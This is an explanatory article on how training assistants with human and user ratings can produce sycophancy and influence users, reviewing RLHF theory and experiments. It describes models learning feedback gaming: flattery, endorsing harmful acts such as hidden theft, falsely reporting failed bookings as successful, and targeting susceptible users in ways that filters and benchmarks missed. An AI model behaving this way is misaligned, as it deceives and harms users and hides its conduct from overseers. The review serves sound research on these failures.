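# How AI assistants trained on human ratings influence their users' styles and preferences

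## How ratings train an assistant and how the assistant may change its users

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that produce text one word or part of a word at a time. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text, then adjust it to hold a conversation. Part of this adjustment uses ratings, in which people read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Further training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones people preferred.

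Ratings shape how an assistant talks, but this doesn't establish that the assistant changes how its users talk or what they like and believe. A daily user might learn to phrase requests to get the best answers, pick up the assistant's turns of phrase, or come to expect its tone from other people. These effects could be large or too small to notice, and they could have causes unrelated to ratings.

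### Feedback training step by step

After its first stage of training, a language model does little more than continue text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows how one such model continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush's name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. A model with the later training gave his name and his dates in office, then stopped.

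Feedback training means training a model to produce answers that people, or a model of people's judgements, rate highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the standard method dates from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. Developers first train the model on about ten thousand sample requests with good answers, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. They then collect comparisons between answers (InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this) and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Finally, the assistant answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

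The reward model gives each answer a number. To get from choices to numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. If two answers to the same request have the scores r1 and r2, then, in the form that *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives,

chance that a rater prefers answer 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

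Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these predicted chances match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, and a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats the reward model as a proxy rather than a measuring device. The comparisons also leave its scores poorly determined for answers unlike any the raters saw.

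That weakness explains the other half of the recipe. An assistant pushed hard towards a high score will end up with answers that suit the reward model and nobody else. Developers therefore train it to maximise

average predicted reward − β × drift from the starting model

where drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the assistant's probabilities for its various answers have moved from where they began. The number β sets the price of moving.

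An example with invented numbers shows how the two formulas work together. Lambert contrasts two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells the user to stop overthinking it, and the other acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run. Suppose 73 of 100 people prefer the second, warmer reply. The reward model then fits a reward gap of about 1 between the two, because 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is 0.73. Suppose also that the starting assistant gives only these two replies, each half the time. The mix that maximises reward minus penalty then has odds of exp(1/β) to 1 in favour of the warm reply. With β at 1, the assistant gives the warm reply 73% of the time, the same as the share of raters who preferred it. With β at 0.25, the odds are about 55 to 1, and it gives the warm reply 98% of the time.

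The 27 people who wanted the brisk reply now hardly ever get it. A fair-sized majority and a weak penalty were enough to make the warm reply win 98 times in 100, without anyone deciding that it should. Real training has far more possible answers and rarely reaches the exact optimum, but the tendency is familiar. Lambert explains the length of assistants' answers in a similar way. Many raters, judging quickly, find a longer answer more thorough or trustworthy, and training on their average preference makes models wordy for everyone, including users who like terse replies.

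### Ratings from annotators and from users

Annotator feedback comes from people whom developers pay to compare or score answers. They follow written instructions and often work through an outside company. Their judgements are expensive, and Lambert puts the cost of a single comparison at a dollar or more in 2026. User feedback consists of signals from people using the product, such as a thumbs-up, an emoji reaction or continuing the conversation. It costs almost nothing and comes from the people the assistant is meant to serve. Some companies that collect it don't train on it and only use it to compare one version of a model with the next.

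Training an assistant directly on user feedback can have odd results. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta using the heart that users of its chatbot can attach to a message. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts relative to helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned live users to the versions. The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version trained with none, a rise from about 10 to about 13 per 10,000 messages. Its tone was more cheerful, and it asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. The share of its messages containing "bye" was also higher, at 2.8% compared with 0.72%, and some of these farewells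 came in conversations that the user had given no sign of ending. Users tend to leave a heart as a conversation closes, so the reward model scored farewells highly.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes the same problem in a conversational system. Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up favoured long answers over asking what the user meant. Thumbs-up also clustered at the end of conversations, among the thanks and good-nights. The developers concluded that such models were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, this was one of several changes that may together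 have made the model more sycophantic.

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. An assistant may agree with a mistaken opinion, give up a correct answer when the user asks "are you sure?", or praise weak work. Friendliness alone does not count. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, measured sycophancy in conversations where people sought personal guidance. It used an automatic classifier to check whether the assistant was willing to push back, praised in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly whatever the person wanted to hear. Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in May 2026.

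Annotators can also be swayed by flattery. Lambert mentions an open question about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, since someone rating replies to their own opinions has a reason to favour agreement. Users always judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves.

### What else shapes an assistant

As of 2026, human ratings are one of several methods used to train assistants. Developers also write long specifications of how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and Anthropic uses its document in training. Other AI models now do much of the comparing. They pick the better of two answers using written principles, or grade an answer against a list of criteria written for that prompt. Lambert puts the cost of such a judgement at less than a cent. For mathematics and programming, developers can often reward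 answers that a program has checked instead of relying on opinion.

Human ratings still play a central role in this later stage of training, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude conversations by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. They can also influence a model indirectly, because an AI judge has usually been trained on feedback itself. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy but not very biased, while AI comparisons are consistent but carry systematic biases into the model.

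All this makes it hard to tell where a habit came from. An assistant's warmth may come from raters who liked warmth, a paragraph in a specification, or the preferences of an AI judge. Comparing two commercial products cannot show which, because they differ in all these respects. The Meta experiment is informative because its three assistants differed only in the weight given to hearts.

### Four links from ratings to changed users

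For ratings to change users, and for the change to feed back into training, four things have to happen.

1. Ratings favour certain answers, for instance warm, long or agreeable ones.
2. The trained assistant serves some user styles better than others, or displays a style of its own. User style is how a person addresses the assistant: tone, politeness, dialect, length, directness and choice of words.
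3. Users adapt to the assistant, by asking in the way that works, or they absorb something from it, such as a phrase, a taste or an opinion.
4. The changed users supply the next ratings, and the next assistant learns from preferences that the previous one helped to form.

Most studies provide evidence for only one or two links in this chain, which does not establish the whole. Han and colleagues showed that rewarding an assistant for hearts changes it and that the changed assistant collects more hearts. But users could have given more hearts without any change in their tastes, simply because they saw more messages of a kind they already liked. A study finding that people pick up words an assistant uses often would show that users absorb its style, but not whether those words came from ratings, a specification or the model's initial training text.

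The hardest step to observe is when users whom the assistant has changed go on to rate it. With user feedback this can happen quickly, since the people who talk to the assistant also rate it. With annotators it happens slowly if at all, and only to the extent that they use assistants themselves or change through the work. Lambert lists how repetitive labelling shifts a labeller's own preferences as one of the field's unanswered questions.

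This loop can arise even when the system gains nothing by changing people. In standard training, the prompts come from a fixed collection and the assistant's answer to one prompt doesn't affect the next, so the assistant isn't rewarded for making a user easier to please later. A system has an influence incentive when it can score higher by changing the person who rates it, which requires a different training setup. Users may still become more like an assistant trained in the standard way, much as people pick up the accent of a town they move to.

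### Designed features and second-order effects

A developer who wants children to be polite might build a household assistant that praises a child for saying "please". The praise is a designed feature, an influence on users that the developer intended. Another assistant might have no such rule but happen to give slightly better answers to polite requests. A child who uses it for a year may pick up the same habit because saying "please" works. This habit is a second-order effect, an influence on users that follows from training or design but was not its aim.

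Someone watching the two children could not tell which assistant each had grown up with. The cases differ in what the developers were trying to do, and the evidence for that is in specifications, product announcements and internal records. Foreseeing an effect does not change how it is classified. If the second developer had measured the advantage of polite requests before release and left it in place, the child's habit would have been foreseeable but still a second-order effect.

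A single product can have both kinds of influence. The purpose of Meta's training was to get users to leave more hearts. If some of those users had also begun to find their friends' messages cold without exclamation marks, that would have been a second-order effect, which Meta's researchers did not test for.

### Changes in behaviour, taste and values

A child who says "please" to a machine because it gets results has changed their behaviour. That may be all that has changed, and the child may be as blunt as ever with a brother or sister. If the child comes to enjoy polite talk and dislike rudeness, their taste has changed too. Their considered values would also have changed if they became convinced that people owe each other courtesy, applied that belief in new situations, and stood by it after thinking it over.

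Sharma and colleagues similarly distinguish values, the "deeper guiding principles" that hold across situations, from preferences, which operate only in particular instances. They do not treat a change in behaviour as a harm in itself, since most technology exists to change what people do. By their standard, someone who has a GPS receiver and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but has not been harmed. They contrast this with a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The person knows the facts and cares about the forest, but comes under unnoticed pressure while talking with an assistant and concludes that economic needs should override the forest's protection. Although the person still has the facts right, the judgement about what matters is no longer their own.

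Changes in behaviour, taste and values require different evidence. Chat records can show a change in behaviour, such as requests growing shorter or more polite. Researchers can see a change in taste in what people choose when the assistant no longer rewards the choice. To find a change in values, they have to ask people what they value and why, then ask again later, when the conversation is no longer fresh. A thumbs-up records approval at one moment and cannot replace any of this evidence. In Claude's feedback data, Sharma and colleagues found above-average approval for the conversations they judged most likely to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

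## Theory: when approval can be raised by changing the user

Suppose an assistant can answer a question candidly or with flattery. Users rate the candid answer 0.70 on average and the flattering one 0.60. Flattery also has a 50% chance of changing the user, who from then on rates flattery 0.95 and still rates candour 0.70. The numbers are invented, but they are enough to create an influence incentive.

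If the assistant answers only once, candour wins by 0.70 to 0.60. Now let it answer twice, and let training add up the two ratings. Candour both times earns 1.40. An assistant that flatters first earns 0.60 and can then give whichever answer suits the user. Half the users have changed and rate flattery 0.95, while the other half still prefer candour at 0.70. The expected total is

0.60 + (0.5 × 0.95) + (0.5 × 0.70) = 0.60 + 0.475 + 0.35 = 1.425

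The margin is small, and it disappears if the assistant cannot tell which users have changed, because flattering everyone twice earns only 1.375. Over three turns, though, even an assistant that treats everyone alike does better by flattering throughout. It earns about 2.24, against 2.10 for candour, because half the users have changed by the second answer and three-quarters by the third. The developer asked only for high ratings, and the incentive to flatter comes from adding up those ratings over a period in which the rater can change.

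### Hidden incentives

A system can have an incentive without ever acting on it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied what determines whether it does. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. For instance, a news recommender can get more of its predictions right by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer. They call an incentive to cause these shifts hidden if the learning method would not lead the system to act on it even with unlimited training.

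One of their tests is a game that a program plays against its past self. Cooperating loses the program half a point now but gains it a whole point in the next round, like flattery in the example above. The researchers trained the program only on the current round's reward, which should have taught it never to cooperate. With ordinary learning methods, it almost always learned not to. The researchers then added population-based training, a common procedure that trains many copies of a program and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Copies that happened to cooperate had better rounds, so the selection step kept them, even though no copy had been rewarded for looking ahead.

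Cooperation also emerged without selection. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. When a program mostly repeats its previous move, its cooperative moves tend to fall in good rounds, so Q-learning may assign a higher value to cooperating.

As a remedy, the researchers rotated the copies through separate environments so that no copy could benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the small tests, with some exceptions, but failed in a simulated news recommender where users grew fonder of the topics they saw.

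### Which version of the user should count

Training an assistant to maximise approval assumes that there is one set of preferences to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, in which a system takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", θ, which covers everything that affects how they rate, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function. The same answer can therefore get one score before the person changes and another afterwards, and somebody has to decide which scores count towards the total.

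In their main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores this at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he scores it at +100. If the system simply adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, converting him produces a net gain from the third step (−100 + 100 + 100). They prove a more general result for simple settings where the change is predictable and irreversible. If the best long-run average score after the change exceeds the best without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal strategy changes the person, because the initial loss occurs only once and the gain recurs at every step.

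Shortening the horizon does not reliably solve the problem. A recommender that optimizes only one step ahead will recommend clickbait, because users' disappointment and loss of trust come later. This is partly why YouTube became interested in longer horizons.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives. Besides Bob, the table uses their example of Derek, which they adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike being one.

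| Objective | Whose scores count | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts Bob, because the converted Bob approves |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Ignores all earlier objections, and converts Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Holds people to their old views, and keeps Derek writing poetry in misery |
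| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people develop further, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with a ban on altering their development | Often leaves inaction as the only permitted course |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Chooses clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
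| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the developer picks as correct | Requires a contestable choice, and can still push the person away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which must find the outcome at least as good as inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only permitted course |

Real-time reward is the closest to collecting thumbs-up during a conversation. It can also wrongly reward an assistant for making users give higher scores in general, even if they never come to like what it did to them. Suppose a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and after being influenced scores them at 25 and 20. The person prefers inaction by the same margin before and after, but the sum of scores favours influence because the changed person scores everything higher.

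ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal and the hardest to abuse, but in Bob's case it only permits leaving him alone. It would also rule out much that people value. A personal trainer who nudges a tired client until the client has energy and is glad of the nudging poses a similar mathematical problem, but many readers will feel differently about it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure alone sometimes cannot identify the right objective, and that developers must make an ethical judgement about which influence is acceptable. Their cases are small and built to expose failures, so they show that no objective on the list is safe everywhere, but not how often each would fail in a real product.

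### Taking the incentive away

Developers might avoid choosing among versions of the user if they could train a system without rewarding it for changing the user. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to do this. They call a part of the world "delicate" when it is hard to specify what should happen to it and easy to cause harm by deliberately influencing it, and they give a person's political beliefs as an example. An action can raise the reward through several causal paths, and their method counts only the paths that do not pass through the delicate part. The developer calculates the reward as if the user's preferences had stayed the same, or had changed only as they would have under some default behaviour.

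Their illustration is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. With a path-specific objective, the agent calculates the value of the short path as if the person were still standing there, finds that pushing gains nothing, and goes the long way. If the person has already fallen in by accident, it takes the short path.

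In the flattery example, the same calculation removes the incentive to change the user. If the second rating is computed as if the user had not changed, flattery followed by candour scores 1.30, while candour twice still scores 1.40. But the assistant will still flatter a user who already prefers flattery.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in Krueger's simulated recommender. It slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Preferences changed even when the recommender chose topics at random, because the simulated users always grew to like the topics they were shown. Accurate recommendations changed preferences faster because they repeated the same topics. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that behaviour not aimed at changing it is unlikely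 to damage it. The researchers suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but acknowledge that proving stability looks hard. The method also needs an estimate of how the user would have developed otherwise, which experiments cannot provide beyond a single step without further assumptions.

### Drift without an incentive

The flattery example can produce the same kind of drift. Take an assistant that looks only one turn ahead and must treat all users alike. If a share p of users has already changed, candour earns 0.70 from everyone and flattery earns

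0.95p + 0.60(1 − p) = 0.60 + 0.35p

Flattery earns a higher average rating than candor once 0.35p exceeds 0.10, which means p is above 0.286, or about 29% of users. The assistant has been candid until then, so it cannot have changed those users. They may have picked up their taste for flattery from an earlier model, a rival product or their friends. Once their share passes 29%, the assistant flatters everyone, and each turn changes half of the users not yet changed. The share rises to about 64% after one turn and 82% after two. The average rating climbs from 0.70 towards 0.95, and a developer watching it would think the product was steadily improving.

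The assistant never gained by changing its users. It gave the answer that they, on average, rated highest at the time. A path-specific objective would not help, because there is no incentive to change users for it to remove. Personalisation would help, at least in this example, because a one-turn assistant that could tell users apart would flatter only those who already liked flattery. Over two turns, however, the same ability makes flattery raise approval.

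### How training enlarges a bias in the ratings

Real training adjusts probabilities, so a model can start to flatter more without reaching a threshold. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which training amplifies a bias in the ratings. It treats the raters as fixed and considers questions in which the user signals a false belief.

Their starting point is the objective from the introduction, average reward minus β times drift. (Their own β is the inverse of the one used here.) The assistant that maximises it gives each answer a probability proportional to

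starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Now divide the possible answers into those that agree with the false belief and those that correct it. Let p be the share of agreeing answers before training. Let M1 be the average of exp(reward / β) among the agreeing answers and M0 the average among the correcting ones, weighting each answer by how often the starting model gives it. Then

change in the agreeing share = p(1 − p)(M1 − M0) / (pM1 + (1 − p)M0)

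Agreement increases exactly when M1 is larger than M0. If a model already corrects the mistake nearly every time, the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero, so the model's behavior changes little.

Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, all agreeing answers have the same reward, and so do all correcting ones. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives a reward gap of about 0.41 between the two kinds of answer. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, training raises this to 27% with β at 1, 56% with β at 0.25, and 94% with β at 0.1.

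When rewards vary among both agreeing and non-agreeing answers, the effect on agreement also depends on the strength of training. Weak training increases agreement if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Under strong training, the exponential weighting of rewards gives most weight to the highest-scoring answers, so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase agreement even if agreeing answers score worse on average.

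The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. It depends on the average of the log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), where s is the share of raters who choose the agreeing answer. This average can favour correction even when most raters usually choose agreement, because strong objections to a few bad answers can outweigh a mild, widespread preference for agreement. For example, if raters choose agreement 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is negative and the reward model will favour correction. The result holds exactly if the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices; otherwise the bias has to exceed the model's error.

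To see how common the gap is, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each question in a set and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers then had a model produce several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Optimising for these rewards therefore reduced sycophancy on more questions than it increased it.

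Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty of β × ln(M1 / M0) from the reward of every agreeing answer, whenever that number is positive. In the 60% example the penalty is 0.41, exactly the reward gap, and agreement stays at 20%. Of all the models that agree with false beliefs no more than the starting model did, the corrected one is closest in KL divergence to what training would otherwise have produced. The penalty keeps sycophancy from growing but does not reduce what was already there. It also requires a detector that recognises agreement with a false belief, even when the answer conveys it only by selective framing. If the detector is unreliable, training may teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues prove that their penalty is the smallest sufficient one, but do not train a model with it.

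They also conjecture that the bias will be greater when the person who wrote a prompt rates the answers, because that person is more likely to share the mistake in it. If they are right, replacing annotators with users would make sycophancy worse even if no user ever changed.

### When people and models learn from each other

Users who take their views from an assistant may pass those views on to the next assistant. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this as a group of people and one AI system trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements of it. The AI system learns from everyone's current beliefs, and each person also learns from the AI system's belief.

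The trouble is that people treat its opinion as independent evidence. A user who believes the number is 12 contributes to the system's estimate, hears something close to 12 in reply, and becomes more confident. The system then learns from this greater confidence. In the model, λ1 is the weight that the system gives to each person's belief and λ2 is the weight that people give to the system's, where 1 means as much as one's own. With N − 1 people and one AI system, each trip from people to system and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by

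(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2

If each round trip multiplies the weight of people's existing beliefs by less than 1, the influence of those beliefs fades and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If the factor is above 1, their influence grows faster than new evidence can arrive, and the group becomes increasingly certain of a wrong number. With 100 people, this happens once both weights exceed 0.1. At 0.2 each, the factor is 4.

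In this model, no one gains by changing anyone else, so lock-in can occur without an incentive to influence people, as can the drift to flattery. It does require that people never allow for the system having learned from them. Qiu and colleagues note that people probably give less weight to each voice as a group grows, and that fact-checking and abilities that models acquire without human opinions work against lock-in. Applying the model to tastes takes care because there is no true value for them to differ from, but people's tastes could still converge and become harder to change by the same mechanism.

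The researchers also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model held opinions on a topic and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the group's views. On all four topics tested, the group ended near one extreme. However, the copies had instructions to trust the authority, and language models may not revise opinions as people do. Evidence from real users is mixed. In about 840,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over time among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend turned downwards when new versions arrived, which fits the hypothesis, but the researchers say they are not yet certain of the cause.

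### The objection that training looks only one turn ahead

One objection is that most assistants never face the two-turn choice and so have no incentive to change users. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues themselves described standard RLHF as optimising only the next response, and paid annotators supply the ratings.

This is largely right about users, but it does not remove the incentive to influence whoever gives the rating. Annotators rate an answer after reading it, so the answer itself can influence them. If flattery works on half of them, its expected rating is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775, which beats candour in a single turn. The change only has to last until they give the rating. Carroll and colleagues interpret flattery, an authoritative tone and hiding information as ways of winning over the annotator. Users then receive a style that worked on annotators.

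Repeated retraining can also lead an assistant to the strategy of a system that plans ahead, even if no version of the assistant does so. Suppose the developers record each user's total rating over a session of two answers, train a program to predict that total, and have the assistant always give the answer with the highest prediction. The first version is candid apart from occasional random flattery. In its records, sessions that open with flattery total 1.30 and those that open with candour total 1.40, but users who have changed prefer flattery in the second answer. The second version therefore opens candidly and flatters only those users. In its records, the few sessions that happened to open with flattery now total 1.425, so the third version opens with flattery, as a system that planned ahead would.

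Carroll and colleagues prove that this procedure converges on the same strategy as reinforcement learning over the whole period if the predictions are accurate enough. They had in mind recommenders such as YouTube's in 2016, which chose each video by its expected effect on viewing time for the session. They also caution that accurate predictions are hard to get and that real users change for many other reasons.

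The reply depends on what the developers record. Ratings of single answers don't record what happened later, so a model retrained on them cannot learn that changing users raises approval. It can only follow users' tastes as they change, as in the 29% example. Session totals and return rates do contain information about later effects, as does a comparison between model versions that runs long enough for users to change. A company that uses user feedback only to choose the next release, and not for training, is still selecting among models, as Krueger's population-based training did, although nobody has shown that selecting among a handful of releases is strong enough to have the same effect. Training on whole conversations directly creates an incentive to change users, and experiments with simulated users have tested what models learn from it.

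## Training experiments: what models learn from users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. The model already had safety training and, at the start, gave harmless answers in almost all cases.

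Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. In each round of training, the assistant replied to a sample of these, and a simulated user rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, so 160 conversations yielded ten of each. They then trained the assistant to make the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely, and used the new version in the next round. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can learn from separate good and bad examples, so it doesn't need pairs of answers to the same request, which real products seldom collect.

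They did this in four settings.

| Setting | What raised the simulated user's rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as drinking, gambling or theft | Encourage the behaviour and leave out its consequences |
| Booking assistance | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim success, cast doubt on the trip, or carry on as if it had never tried to book |
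| Action advice | A good experience after taking a risky step, such as trying cigarettes | Omit the risks, so that more users took the step |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's position | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a scratch-card habit wonders about taking medication from work and selling it. The trained model calls the plan clever and suggests watching the inventory so nobody notices.

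These settings reward different kinds of behaviour, and only some of it involves changing the user. In therapy talk and political questions, users arrive with a desire or an opinion, and the model scores well by endorsing it. In booking assistance, it scores well if the user holds a false belief until after giving the rating. Action advice comes closest to the influence incentive described in the previous section, because the model scores higher when it changes what an undecided user does. Even there, the simulated user exists only for one conversation. Williams and colleagues call all of this "feedback gaming" and reserve the word "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, for instance in a person's preferences or values. Their experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit users as they are, but it did not measure whether such a model would lastingly change real people.

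### Two users in a hundred

Because few people want a therapy chatbot to approve of theft, the researchers divided the simulated therapy users into a susceptible group, who rated encouragement highly, and a larger group who did not. The assistant could read a short profile of each user, much as a commercial assistant might use its memory of earlier conversations. Susceptible users had traits such as being easily convinced by the chatbot, while the others were independent. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

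A hypothetical example shows why so small a minority is enough. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and sound advice 7. An assistant that can't tell users apart gains by encouraging everyone only if more than about 56% are susceptible, but one that can tell them apart gains by encouraging just the susceptible users, however few there are. If 2% are susceptible, singling them out raises the average rating from 6.96 to 7.04. That increase is too small to notice on a satisfaction chart, but selecting the best-rated conversations magnifies its effect. If the top sixteenth of conversations become the thumbs-up examples and only susceptible users give a 9, their conversations make up almost a third of those examples.

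As in the previous section's flattery example, telling users apart protects those who prefer candour. Here it also hides the harm from anyone who samples conversations at random.

Half the users in the follow-up tests were susceptible. In one test, the user profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The model still learned to target the susceptible users, and did so faster than when their profiles had described them as gullible. The researchers suspect that a word like "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful. In another test, both groups opened the conversation identically, so the model had to tell them apart by their later messages. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

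*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), which studies training on the satisfaction of a mixed group of users, separates two changes that such tests can fail to distinguish. A model may become more willing to endorse any user, or it may get better at telling users who are at fault from those who are not. Similarly, the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment changed its behaviour only towards susceptible users when the profile contained a clear cue, but some of the harm also affected other users when it did not.

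### Why the safeguards and standard tests fell short

The researchers tried adding safety data from two public collections of conversations in which people had marked the harmless or more helpful answer. Harmful behaviour fell little, even when this data made up 75% of the training data. A likely reason is that a model can learn from the safety data to be harmless in general and still learn from users' thumbs-up ratings to make exceptions for certain users.

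The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a plain instruction, a list of principles, and a harm scale from 1 to 5, with anything above 2 removed. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best everywhere. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed. In booking assistance and action advice, the filter often missed the problem entirely. Filtering did stop the booking assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant then learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Users might never suspect manipulation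 in such a question, although they would soon notice a missing ticket.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly missed the harmful behaviour that models learned in training. Scores often stayed about the same after training, even when every simulated user was susceptible, and when only 2% were, the scores did not differ from the original model's. The tests use general questions, which lack the cues that trigger the behaviour. Adding safety data to the training improved the scores but left the therapy model about as harmful as before, so a developer relying on the scores would have thought the problem was shrinking. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting the model's answers to the kinds of conversation used in training, which outsiders usually cannot do.

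When the researchers let the model reason in writing before answering, the reasoning did not help much either, because it nearly always justified the harmful reply by appealing to the user's well-being.

### What the simulation leaves open

Williams and colleagues designed the feedback to be exploitable. The booking tool always fails, and risky actions end well for the simulated user, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. They wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. The finding about small minorities makes the artificial ratings less of a problem, since some real users probably do reward bad advice, though we don't know how many.

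The models are also small and more than two years old. Training had similar effects on three sizes of Gemma 2, a Google model family, up to 27 billion parameters, so a quirk of one model is an unlikely explanation. The effects could still differ in the assistants of late 2026, which have had much more safety training but are also better at inferring what a user is like.

The theory in the previous section predicts stronger influence when training adds up ratings over a longer period. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns and did not see significantly more harm than with one or two. Because training became unstable, they attribute this result to their method, so their work does not test the prediction.

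### Hearts from live users

Unlike this simulation, Meta's experiment, described in the introduction, involved real users. Han and colleagues gave hearts no weight in one version of the assistant, a weight of 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. Hearts rose 28% with the aggressive version and 9.7% with the moderate one.

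Helpfulness scores, which came from a reward model Meta had trained on annotators' comparisons, fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive version. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both. Users seldom put a heart on a refusal, so the model that predicted hearts sometimes penalised correct refusals. It was also poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. The gains were greatest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Unlike many kinds of preference training, this one hardly changed the length of answers.

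The 28% gain is solid, but the moderate version's 9.7% gain is less certain than it looks. Each version answered at least a million prompts, and the researchers' calculation treats every prompt as an independent trial. But one person can send many prompts, and someone who gives hearts freely will give several. Allowing for this would widen the margins of error, and the 9.7% gain was only just significant without that adjustment (p = 0.034).

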